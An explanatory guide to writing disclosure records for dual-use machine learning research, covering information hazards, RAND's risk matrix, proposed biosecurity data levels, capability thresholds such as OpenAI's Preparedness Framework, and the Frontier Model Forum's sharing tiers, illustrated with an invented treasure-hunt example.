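# Disclosure and documentation records for dual-use machine learning research

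## What a disclosure record is and what it must leave out

Some machine learning research can help people do harm as well as good. Software that screens molecules for new medicines might also help someone find poisons, and a model that finds flaws in programs can be used to repair them or to break in. Researchers who do such work often publish only part of it. A disclosure record is a document stating how they classified the work, who reviewed it, what they released and what they withheld. They keep the record separate from the research content so that an outsider can judge the decision without seeing that content.

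A drug-discovery study that Fabio Urbina and colleagues published in March 2022 shows what a disclosure record can include and what it must leave out. Hendrix (2022), in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*, recounts that a Swiss government laboratory had invited the researchers to a conference to consider how their field might pose security problems. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how a thought experiment about deliberately optimising for harm then became a computational proof, and calls the result a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to look for drugs. The researchers reported that the misuse was possible but did not publish the compounds that their software had proposed.

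Much of what outsiders know about the study concerns its governance. Its authors worked at a North Carolina company, King's College London and the Swiss laboratory. A security conference prompted the work, and US public health grants had supported the company's software. None of these facts would help anyone make the compounds. The compounds, data and software settings are research content, which a record must leave out. A disclosure record also provides a place for other governance facts that have no fixed place in a journal article: who decided what to hold back, under which policy, whether the withheld files still exist, and when anyone will review the decision.

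### The basic terms

The definitions all use the same harmless example. A town holds a yearly treasure hunt, and a research team trains a model to guess the prize's location from the organisers' clues.

**Dual-use research** is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. The organisers could use the model to find clues that are too easy, and a cheat could use it to spoil the hunt. Nearly any knowledge can be misused, so governments and institutions usually reserve their oversight for a smaller class of research. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) took their threshold from the 2024 US policy, which covered findings that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification" to pose a significant threat. The White House Office of Science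 and Technology Policy's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced that policy in July 2026. Such changes are a good reason for the writer of a record to name the scheme and its version as well as the label.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an **information hazard** as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False claims fall outside this definition. The information need not be detailed. Bostrom distinguishes specific data from general ideas and points out that merely showing something is possible can encourage others to try it, so even the sentence "the model succeeded" can carry some risk. The paper catalogues ways that knowledge can cause harm but does not estimate how often this happens or how the harm compares with the benefits, so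 it is not evidence that a particular finding is dangerous.

An **attention hazard** arises from pointing people to a harmful possibility, even without details or when the facts are already public. Suppose an old guidebook in the town library lists the organisers' favourite hiding places. Anyone may read it, but few cheats would think to look. A record with the line "we withheld our analysis of the library guidebook" would lead them to it. Bostrom explains that an attacker has to search countless ways to do harm for the promising ones, and a defender's list of worst fears shortens that search. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book in Bostrom's judgement, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. The AI industry has since adopted the term, for instance in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the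 Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

**Operational detail** is information that helps someone carry out a harmful act. In the treasure hunt, it would be the bench and the hour when nobody is watching it. **Capability-improving detail** helps someone make a model better at a hazardous task. It would be the file that matches past clues to past hiding places, or the training settings that raised the model's success rate. Capability-improving detail is easier to overlook because it doesn't describe a harmful act. It can also stay useful for longer. The file would still help a cheat in later years, when knowing about the bench is no longer useful.

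### Who reads a record, and what they need from it

Other researchers want to know whether they can rely on a result when they cannot see everything behind it, and whom to ask for the rest. Editors need to know whether anyone competent weighed the risk before the manuscript reached them, and whether the omissions break the journal's rules. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and other organisations that works on AI practice, describes a hypothetical team that withholds its training data out of caution and loses its place at a conference that requires public data. Funders want to know whether the team kept to the terms of the grant. In another Partnership on AI scenario, researchers discover a serious risk halfway through a project whose funding depends on full publication.

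A regulator needs to know who is accountable and whether a complete version exists to inspect, which matters, for instance, under California's rule on redactions (marked removals from a document that exists in a fuller version). Members of the public have less use for the details, but they need to know whether anyone who did not stand to gain examined the risk, and what resulted.

A developer uses a model report, also called a model card or system card, to describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They looked at methodology, which outsiders need to check a safety claim. A disclosure record instead covers the decision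 about what to publish, and it can accompany a model report, an article or a dataset.

Six fields answer most of the readers' questions. The entries on the right continue the invented example.

| Field | What the writer states | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk category | The class of hazard, with the scheme and its version | Category B (could spoil one event), Town Hunt Scheme, 2026 version |
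| Review status | The stage of the risk review, its date and the body responsible | Review complete, 3 March 2026, Hunt Fairness Panel |
| Release decision | What is public, shared under conditions, delayed or withheld | Article public; code for hunt organisers under agreement; model withheld |
| Kinds of material withheld | The type of each item, without its content | Trained model; one dataset; two pages of methods |
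| Responsible people | Who did the work, who decided, who answers questions | Project lead; panel chair; panel secretary as contact |
| Re-evaluation date | The date or condition for reconsidering each restriction | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the organisers change how they write clues |

The field for responsible people should name more than the investigator. Atanda and colleagues divide the work between the investigator, the organisation's leadership and an independent review body, because researchers who govern only themselves can fall short. The record also needs a re-evaluation date. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out that nobody can take back a disclosure, whereas an organisation can lift a restriction at any time. That favours caution under uncertainty, but it also means a restriction can last indefinitely through neglect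 unless someone has publicly committed to reviewing it.

### Leaks and empty statements

A disclosure record can itself help someone misuse the research. A writer may accidentally include operational or capability-improving detail in a field meant for something else, for example by listing a withheld file whose name reveals its contents. It is harder to notice when harmless pieces of information combine into something dangerous. The US National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) reports that workshop participants worried about such pieces adding up to a harmful capability. If one study explains how to get from A to B and the next how to get from B to C, a reviewer has to ask whether the route from A to C is dangerous. Some participants added that AI systems can now gather scattered material that used to be safe because it was obscure. Before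 release, a writer therefore has to read the draft record alongside the article, the code and anything else the team has made public, since most participants regarded open release as effectively irreversible.

A record can also fail in the opposite way, by containing too little to check. No reader could disprove the statement "We followed responsible practices and withheld sensitive material after internal review." The phrasing "The Hunt Fairness Panel reviewed the work on 3 March 2026 and withheld the trained model" reveals no more about the treasure, and a sceptic can ask the panel whether it is true. If the withheld item is a document, the team can also publish a hash commitment, a short code computed from the hidden text that can later be used to show that nobody altered it.

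Papers often withhold material without explaining why. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents for offensive computer security, half of which withheld source code or prompts. Only 12 of those 27 papers recognised that the work was dual-use, compared with 19 of the 27 that released their material. Withheld material is therefore poor evidence that anyone thought about misuse, since a team may hold back code out of caution, for commercial reasons, or because nobody had time to tidy it.

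A disclosure record needs more than general admissions of uncertainty. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten papers on making AI systems safe and found that nine discussed their limits or remaining risks, while none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person are not enough to establish a rate, and Navaie treats them as a pilot. Even so, a collection of empty disclosure records would show roughly the same pattern, with most admitting uncertainty and none citing an outside check.

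Trying to prevent leaks can leave a record with little content. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA-synthesis company that had worked with Microsoft on a study of protein-design tools, told the National Academies workshop that reviewers' opinions had varied widely. He said the least risk-tolerant reviewers can have outsized influence because authors keep cutting until everyone is satisfied. He wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards so that reviewers would at least be disagreeing about the same thing.

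### Why habits from computer security may not fit

AI researchers take much of their language for these decisions from computer security. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker first and the public later, usually once a patch is ready. When OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, it used the security term and called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Its critics also drew on computer security. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced Grover, a University of Washington model built to write fake news so that others could study the threat, argues that attackers would build their own model anyway, that knowledge of an attack helps defenders prepare, and that secrecy is poor protection.

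Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether such arguments hold outside software by comparing what a publication adds for attackers with what it adds for defenders. Attackers gain if they would not have had the knowledge otherwise and are able to use it, so the biggest gain goes to people skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it. Defenders gain if the knowledge leads to a remedy that works and is not too burdensome to adopt. Disclosure does well on this test in software, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and updates spread automatically over the internet. Software flaws are also easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so an attacker might well have found a disclosed flaw unaided.

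AI misuse often exploits something that nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Partnership on AI similarly notes that fake video exploits human eyesight, so there is no manufacturer to warn. Automatic detection may help less than hoped. Grover's developers found that after their detector had filtered the model's articles, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many of them. Detecting fake voices might require surveillance of ordinary calls.

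Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every team reasons that way, no team's restraint ever matters. Shevlane and Dafoe would rather researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

They tentatively conclude that publishing will be a net loss for security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They base this on the structure of the problem and a handful of examples, without measurements, and expect the answer to vary between strands of research. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) raises the same concern about biological risks, also tentatively. The argument is strong enough that "we followed standard security practice" is not a sufficient reason in a record. The writer has to identify who could act on the information and what remedy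 they could apply. The record should also list withheld material by kind, because different kinds help different people. Code mostly helps less skilled people, a trained model helps those who cannot afford to train one, and a new scientific insight helps experts who had not quite reached it.

### The case for openness

Shevlane and Dafoe consider only the effects of publication on security. They warn that a publication that is bad for security may still be worthwhile for the other benefits of open science, many of which are directly relevant to dual-use work.

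Replication comes first because a reported danger may not be real. If a team announces that a model can do something alarming and nobody else can repeat the test, journals, companies and governments may base restrictions on a mistake. A false reassurance is worse, and just as hard to discover from outside. Repeating experiments also helps newcomers learn, as Partnership on AI notes. The field has little outside verification to lose, since none of Navaie's ten papers had any.

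Open work also lets outsiders find errors that insiders no longer notice, both in the research and in the risk assessment. Diggans told the National Academies workshop that expert comments on risk are essentially opinions, and that nobody can check them by making a suspect protein to see whether it would work as a weapon. Every decision a small closed panel makes will reflect its members' tolerance for risk, and without outside readers no one may notice. Some companies will also abuse the privacy, and Partnership on AI foresees them citing social responsibility to protect intellectual property.

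Openness can also be defended on security grounds, because restrictions keep material from defenders as well as attackers. Wasil and colleagues favour tighter publication policies but concede that careless ones could shut out people who would have found a system's flaws. At the National Academies workshop, Nick Sofroniew of the company EvolutionaryScale said that it had left viral data out of the training of a protein model as a precaution, which made the model less useful to scientists who study viruses to make vaccines. How much defenders lose depends on who they are. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a large platform with its own research staff might reach an unpublished insight without help. A hospital or a small firm probably would not, and publication may be its only warning.

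Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed to the same workshop that researchers take open science as the default and depart from it only for very specific needs. This rule is workable for a record if the writer applies it item by item, keeping the article, the code, the data and the trained model each open unless someone can write down a reason to close it. The record can restore some accountability for whatever remains closed, but not replication or error correction, which require someone outside the team to see the material itself. They can see it through later release or through managed access, in which approved applicants receive the material under an agreement.

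## Assigning a risk category

A risk category is a judgement of how risky a project, finding, dataset or trained model is. A team that decides item by item what to keep open needs a category for each item, because items from the same work can differ widely in risk. In the treasure hunt, the finding that a model can guess hiding places from clues may worry nobody, while the trained model would let any cheat use that finding without skill. The dataset of past clues and hiding places falls somewhere between, because a cheat would still have to train a model on it. If the record gives only "Category B", a reader can't tell whether the panel was worried about the finding, the dataset or the model.

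Most schemes cover one kind of object. Funders, for example, classify projects. *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* (2026), from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), is meant to help them filter out low-risk proposals quickly. Its first question is whether the research takes place entirely on computers. NTI is still developing its guidance for such work and refers funders to other guidelines in the meantime. A machine learning project may therefore finish the screening without a risk category. Its record should state this, because an empty field or the words "low risk" would mislead readers.

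Atanda and colleagues built RAND's framework for the institution's own biosecurity work, to classify the information that a project produces. They excluded technologies, products and equipment, and they warn that laboratory researchers would have to adapt the framework. It suits a finding or a description of a method. A trained model is harder to classify because it contains information but people also use it as a product.

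A project's risk category is also partly a forecast, because someone usually assigns it before the results exist. A project placed in a low category at the proposal stage can still produce a finding that belongs in a high one, so RAND has teams repeat the assessment during and after the work.

### How RAND arrives at a category

The first question is whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type, or amplify an existing one. An investigator who answers "no" can skip the remaining risk questions on the first form. Otherwise, the team describes the possible harm, who might cause it, how severe it could be, and what benefits would be lost if the work stopped or stayed secret. The team assigns numbers later, in five steps.

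1. The team gives scores from 1 to 5 on four questions about likelihood and four about consequences. For likelihood, 1 means "almost no chance" and 5 "almost certainly". For consequences, 1 means "negligible impact" and 5 "catastrophic impact".
2. It averages the likelihood scores and, separately, the consequence scores.
3. It converts each average into what RAND calls an anchored score.
4. It finds the square where the two anchored scores meet on a five-by-five matrix. Each square belongs to one of four risk groups.
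5. It reads off the outcome and the recommended action for that group.

The likelihood scale comes from a directive that US intelligence analysts use to express probability in standard words. The directive has seven ranges, and RAND merged the two lowest and the two highest to get five.

Suppose the hunt team gives likelihood scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, which average 3, and consequence scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3, which average 2. If anchoring leaves these averages unchanged, they match the anchored scores in RAND's worked example of a hypothetical study. The study falls in the intermediate group, and RAND advises continuing the research but publishing the results without the methodology or sensitive datasets.

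| Risk group | Outcome in RAND's wording | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No biosecurity information disclosure risks | Proceed; no further action |
| Intermediate | Some biosecurity information disclosure risks | Proceed; publish without hazardous information such as methods or sensitive datasets |
| High | Major biosecurity information disclosure risks | Proceed; do not release results publicly; share them only with selected people who need to know |
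| Critical | Major biosecurity information disclosure risks | Do not conduct the research |

High and critical risk share the outcome label "major biosecurity information disclosure risks", but only critical risk forbids the research. The record should therefore give the risk group as well as the outcome. It also needs a separate field for the action, because Atanda and colleagues treat the risk group as the main consideration but not the only one. They expect an organisation's leaders to weigh the benefits and the team's written answers before choosing an action.

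The matrix has only five rows and five columns, but most sets of four scores don't average to a whole number. RAND directs users to a scoring form to convert the averages. An average of 2.5 could plausibly become 2 or 3, and near a boundary that choice might change the group. The internal file should therefore keep the original scores and the averages alongside the anchored results.

Averaging can also hide an extreme answer. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 2 have the same average as 1, 1, 1 and 5, but the second team has given one question the highest possible score. The consequence questions concern society's existing means of limiting, preventing, detecting and tracing misuse, which Atanda and colleagues concede may be beyond an investigator's expertise. They accept "I don't know" as an answer and expect the organisation's leaders to look more closely. An "I don't know" can't be averaged, so the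 internal file should show who supplied the missing number.

Atanda and colleagues refined the questions in a tabletop exercise and tried them on RAND projects. They don't report how often two teams would give the same project the same scores. Participants at the National Academies workshop heard about disagreement among reviewers, which suggests that the scores could vary a good deal.

### What the matrix hides

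Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose cheating could end the treasure hunt permanently and cost the town £1 million. If the probability is 0.01%, the expected loss is 0.0001 × £1,000,000 = £100. If it is 1%, the expected loss is 0.01 × £1,000,000 = £10,000, a hundred times as much. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that these two probabilities can fall in the same bin. Both cases would then get the same likelihood score, be placed in the same square and lead to the same advice.

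The problem is worst in the corner of the matrix for very unlikely but very severe events. Atanda and colleagues note that threats of little concern can end up in the intermediate group there. An even chance of losing £200 also has an expected cost of £100, and it might well score 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence, which would make it intermediate too. The same group could therefore hold two projects with expected losses of £100 and one with an expected loss of £10,000. RAND warns that trivial threats will look too serious. The opposite mistake matters more for disclosure decisions, because a team might withhold only its methods when it should also have withheld its results.

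Any matrix of this kind only approximates expected harm, because it sorts continuous quantities into a few bins. Atanda and colleagues cite Louis Anthony Cox's 2008 article "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" for this general criticism. They add that expected harm is itself an approximation, because it leaves out risk aversion. Many people would pay more to avoid a rare catastrophe than to avoid a frequent nuisance with the same expected cost.

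RAND responds by treating the matrix as only one view of a study's risk. For grave but unlikely harms, Atanda and colleagues recommend especially careful judgement, which may include calculating expected harm directly and comparing the case with other events of this kind. This is sensible, but the calculation needs a defensible probability, and new kinds of misuse rarely have past cases from which to estimate one. A scale on which each score represented ten times the probability of the one below would separate 0.01% from 1%, but it would not help a team with no grounds for choosing between them.

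Leaders inside the organisation can read the team's written answers, but the public may see only the risk category, "intermediate". The record could add that the panel considered rare, severe outcomes separately. The panel should make this check for every project and use the same sentence each time, so that the sentence doesn't hint that a particular project has such an outcome.

### Classifying data by what a model could learn

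*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a policy article published in *Science* in February, proposed sorting biological datasets into biosecurity data levels. A companion workshop paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), set out the definitions. A dataset's level depends on which worrying abilities an AI model could be expected to gain from training on it, not on an estimate of the probability of misuse.

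Of the five levels, level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data, which stays unrestricted. Level 1 covers data on the general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 2 covers data on certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, and level 3 covers data on traits of viruses likely to infect people. Level 4 covers data on variants more dangerous than their known natural forms. The proposed access controls build up with each level, from managed access at level 1, through accredited identity and approval of each use, to screening in advance at level 4.

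The scheme is based on the assumption that a model gains abilities closely related to the content of its training data. Some early evidence supports this. The genome model Evo 2, like EvolutionaryScale's protein model, did worse on tasks involving viruses after its developers left viral data out of its training. However, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that some models already make predictions about viruses from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels emphasise. If models can generalise far enough from sequences, the levels will need revision. The workshop paper describes the levels as a vocabulary and a set of hypotheses to test.

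It is also uncertain whether two people would assign the same level. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing dual-use policies for requiring scientists to judge what is "reasonably anticipated", which they consider vague, yet their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase. They recognise that the definitions need more work and want an independent board to specify which virus families, types of data and quantities belong at each level. Investigators would propose a level before collecting data, a committee would review it by a guaranteed deadline, and researchers could appeal.

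The levels remain a proposal, and a record that uses them should present them as such. They would apply only to newly created data. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, so the controls on a file could change even if its contents did not. The levels' name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond, and "level 3" without the name of the scheme could easily mislead a biologist.

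### Classifying models by what they can do

AI developers set capability thresholds, which describe the model capabilities that make certain safeguards necessary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

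Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its abilities would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when they would open a new kind of route without ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and suitable security while it develops one. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release. The thresholds also depend on a baseline. For instance, the High threshold for biology concerns how much more a model would help a novice than unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Without that date, a reader could assume the comparison is with current tools.

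On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Two days later the company released the model broadly, with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains. Astra kept its Critical rating because the rating describes what the model can do, while the decision to release it also depended on the safeguards. In RAND's scheme, "critical" means that the research should not happen at all, so a reader who knew only one scheme would misread the word in a record that used the other without naming it.

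Version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be in force in December 2026. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but no version 3 had appeared by early December. The September announcement about Astra linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, described a framework for its newer training practices as still in progress.

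However, the rules have changed faster than the document. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires extra monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing used. Readers may therefore be unable to tell from a version number alone which requirements applied on a given day, which is one reason to date the label.

Even specialist journalists can confuse versions of a framework. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed harmful persuasion among the high-risk areas in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had removed it from the tracked categories in version 2, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported at the time. Version 2 also split the old model autonomy category. Self-improvement is tracked, but long-range autonomy and self-replication moved to a list for further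 research, so an older autonomy rating has no exact equivalent now.

"OpenAI's safety framework" is too vague a label because OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks, the *Preparedness Framework* and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The latter, published in May 2026, documents how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union.

| Scheme | Object classified | Basis of the category | Place of safeguards | Standing in December 2026 |
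|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND disclosure framework | Information from a project | Scores for likelihood and consequence | Consequence questions cover existing means of preventing and detecting misuse | Working paper, October 2025 |
| Biosecurity data levels | Dataset | What a model could learn from the data | Controls follow from the level | Proposal, February 2026 |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework | Model | Whether its abilities cross a threshold | OpenAI assesses them separately from capability | Version 2, April 2025; rewrite under way |

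None of the three schemes can replace the others. A biology team might reasonably use RAND's groups for its findings and a data level for its training file, provided that it records the two separately. It should not convert one into the other, because neither scheme equates an intermediate finding with level 2 data.

### How much detail to give in public

A very broad label is rarely wrong but nearly useless. "Dual-use" would fit many machine learning papers, and "some biosecurity information disclosure risks" could refer to one paragraph of methods or an entire dataset. People who oversee research have the strongest case for precision. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that effective oversight would benefit from a framework that defines concerning outcomes clearly and specifically.

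A precise risk label can also create an attention hazard. A scheme's published definitions don't identify who holds dangerous material, but once a team applies one to a named file, a thief knows where to find it. A dataset marked level 4 is, by definition, among those that could contribute most to a dangerous model. Bloomfield and colleagues propose strict controls for data at that level, but a team that adopts the label today has to put them in place itself.

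Alarming words have a similar effect even when they reveal no method. OpenAI publicised Astra's possible Critical rating before the rating was certain, citing transparency towards the public and the security community. That makes sense for a company about to release a model to millions of people, who can prepare for what it does. When a small team has locked away a single file, the public has much less to prepare for, and an announcement may mainly draw attention to the file.

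A reasonable compromise is to name the general field of the hazard and its level in a published scheme, such as "Cybersecurity, Critical", without describing how the harm would come about. Before choosing a label, the writer can check how many unrelated projects it might fit. "Category B (could spoil one event)" would fit dozens of projects about the treasure hunt, but "Category B (finds prizes hidden near water)" might fit only one, and cheats would learn from it where to look.

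Sometimes even naming the research field reveals too much, for instance when a laboratory is known for a single line of work. The writer can then publish a broader category and add that the review panel holds a more specific one, so that a regulator knows to ask for it. The team should apply the same policy to its lower-risk projects, because using vague wording only for the serious ones would reveal which they are.

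### What must accompany the label

Every label needs the name and version of the scheme, the date of the rating, what the panel classified and whether the panel assumed any safeguards. For the treasure hunt, a complete entry could read: "Trained model: Category B (could spoil one event), Town Hunt Scheme, 2026 version. Hunt Fairness Panel, 3 March 2026. No safeguards assumed." If the article has its own category, it gets a separate entry.

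People most often leave out the safeguards, which can make a rating badly misleading. Suppose the panel had rated the hunt model as harmless because only the organisers could use it, through a website that refused questions about the current year's prize. The rating would be correct for the website, but not if the team published the model itself, since anyone could then run it without the refusals. If the panel records the safeguards it assumed, a later reader can see that the release has made the old category invalid.

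A provisional rating needs the same information, plus the word "provisional" and a date by which the panel expects to settle it. In Astra's case, 25 days passed between the first warning and the confirmed rating. When the panel settles the rating, it should add the new category beneath the old one and keep both dates, so anyone who acted on the first version can see what it said.

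## Deciding which information is public, shared or withheld

A risk category indicates how concerned a team should be about an item, but not who may see it. Two files in the same category can need different treatment if one is the only evidence for the article's main claim and the other saves readers some work. For each item, the team has to weigh the harm a reader could do with it against what outsiders would lose by not seeing it. The team then assigns the item a disclosure tier, which specifies who may see it. Tiers range from the public, through vetted experts, to a few named parties.

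### Sorting the items

The team first breaks the research into items small enough to decide on separately. "The dataset" is usually too broad. In the treasure hunt, it consists of the clues, the hiding places, the file that matches clues to hiding places, notes on how volunteers did the matching, and the number of entries. A cheat could train a model on the matched file but could do nothing with the number of entries. Withholding the whole dataset would therefore also hide harmless facts that readers need. "The methods" is also too broad because it covers both an ordinary research design and tuning settings that took months to find.

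The team then asks what each item would let a reader do that they couldn't do before. A good answer names the reader and the gain, for example "someone with no programming skill could run the trained model and find this year's prize". The team should compare this with what the same person could already do, and consider the item alongside everything else it has published. An item that adds nothing new may still be an attention hazard, like the guidebook in the town library.

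Next, the team asks what outsiders could not check without the item. This answer should also be specific. For example, without the list of test clues, nobody could tell whether the model had seen them in training and so might have answered from memory. If no claim in the article depends on an item, withholding it hardly affects reviewers, although other researchers may still have wanted to use it.

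Openness is the default, so an item that gives readers no new way to do harm should be public, whether or not a claim depends on it. If an item would help someone cheat and no claim depends on it, the team can withhold it. The difficult items are those that are dangerous but needed to check a claim. Before withholding one, the team should look for a substitute that serves most of the same purpose, such as a redacted version, an average, an invented example of the same difficulty, or a statement from an independent expert who has seen the original. For example, the matched file could stay with the organisers while the article gives its size, the years it covers and how the volunteers checked it.

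### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, has published a brief on sharing information from tests of whether a model could help someone misuse biology. The brief assigns 18 kinds of information to three tiers, based on how widely each should be shared. The tiers reflect the member firms' preliminary thinking after discussions with experts. As a precaution, information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create an information or attention hazard. The Forum's *Publications* page dates the brief to 18 March 2025 and listed no revision as of September 2026.

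Tier 1 is for the public. A report should state the research question, the general field and the kind of test, such as an automated benchmark (a fixed set of questions), a red-team exercise (in which testers attack the model) or a controlled trial. If the benchmark is public, the report should give its methods and results in full. It should also describe the expertise of any human participants and acknowledge the study's limitations. Readers need this information to judge the study, and it seldom helps anyone do harm. But when the results are worrying, the Forum lets groups keep the sub-field private or describe participants only in general terms.

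Four other Tier 1 entries carry an asterisk, meaning the result may move them to a narrower tier. The names of the tested models are normally public, but a report shouldn't draw attention to a model that readily produces harmful information and has weak safeguards. Example tasks are public unless they contain hazardous information. The method of analysis is public unless it specifies abilities that someone could misuse. A summary of the main findings, such as accuracy and the overall risk level, is public, but a finding that points to an exploitable weakness should stay private until the developer has fixed it.

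The Forum's advice on naming models is partly inconsistent. It recommends naming a model that is already public, even though this may add to the hazard, because outside security experts can then help fix the problem. But it also advises against naming a tested model with an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. A team that finds such a vulnerability in a public model can't follow both recommendations, so it should record which one it followed.

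Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers, other developers and key vendors. It includes fully specified threat models (complete accounts of who might cause harm and how), detailed test methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and model enhancements (techniques that raise a model's performance). All of these except the test methods carry an asterisk. For the most destructive threats, the Forum would keep the full threat model mostly private even from these networks.

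Tier 3 is for the few parties responsible for handling the risk, such as the model's developer and sometimes a government agency. It covers specific vulnerabilities, the training data that made a model better at a biological test, and private test datasets. Only the vulnerabilities carry an asterisk, and the Forum would allow these to be shared more widely once the developer has patched them, or after a set period such as 12 months. A set period suits a model that runs on the developer's own servers better than one that people have downloaded, since nobody can patch every copy.

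The Forum gives commercial as well as safety reasons for keeping training data private. A record should separate the two, because different people are competent to judge each kind of reason, and the two may stop applying at different times. Developers can also safely disclose that they left certain material, such as virology, out of their training data.

Under these tiers, the hunt team would publish its research question, its overall success rate and one old clue. It would explain to trusted organisers how it tuned the model. It would tell only the organiser who writes the clues that her habit of rhyming reveals the location.

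### Why a reassuring result calls for more openness

The asterisks cover eight of the 18 entries. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts argue a team should disclose more in every category when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability than when it reports an alarming result. Developers may use such a claim in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

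One reason is that the information is less hazardous. If the hunt model really can't find prizes, its scores, prompts and settings would be of little use to a cheat. The other reason is that the claim is harder to check. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because the testers prompted it badly, or because safeguards made it refuse. Outsiders can't tell which unless the report describes how hard the testers tried. Suppose the hunt team tries a single prompt and the model solves 5 clues out of 100. A cheat with a better prompt might solve 40, and by then the organisers may have released the model, believing it harmless.

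A finding that a model has a dangerous ability needs less supporting detail than a finding that it lacks one, because one well-documented success may be enough to establish it. That documentation may also work as a set of instructions, and the Forum accepts that researchers may in that case publish little more than the overall risk level.

Navaie argues that, for safety claims in general, a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, because those are the failures a safety claim has to rule out. They are also the cases most likely to show an attacker which weaknesses to exploit. A team may therefore have to report the number of failures and describe them without publishing the cases themselves.

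The argument for more openness about what a model cannot do assumes that the claim of inability is correct, which is what outsiders want to check. The test can also be harmful even if the model fails it, since a hazardous question published with its correct answer is just as useful to a human reader when no model can solve it. The extra openness should therefore apply mainly to how the test was run, such as the prompts, time limits and number of attempts.

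Tying openness to results can also reveal the results. If a laboratory publishes long reports when its models fail and a single line when they succeed, readers can infer success from a short report. The team can reduce this problem by assigning provisional tiers before the test and publishing the same basic facts whatever the result.

### What the STREAM standard requires

The Forum's tiers are based on what is safe to publish, whereas *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard published in August 2025, is based on what a reader needs in order to judge a test. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability in model reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Reed and colleagues applied this standard to three developers' reports.

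| Group of criteria | What the model report should give |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat that the test concerns; scores that would suggest the ability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | Number and format of questions; who wrote the answer key; how grading worked and how far graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | Versions tested; safeguards in place; what testers did to bring out the model's best performance |
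| Model performance | Scores with their uncertainty; number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | How human participants did on the test, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | Conclusions about risk; what evidence would have changed them; expected progress; time for review before release; disagreements |

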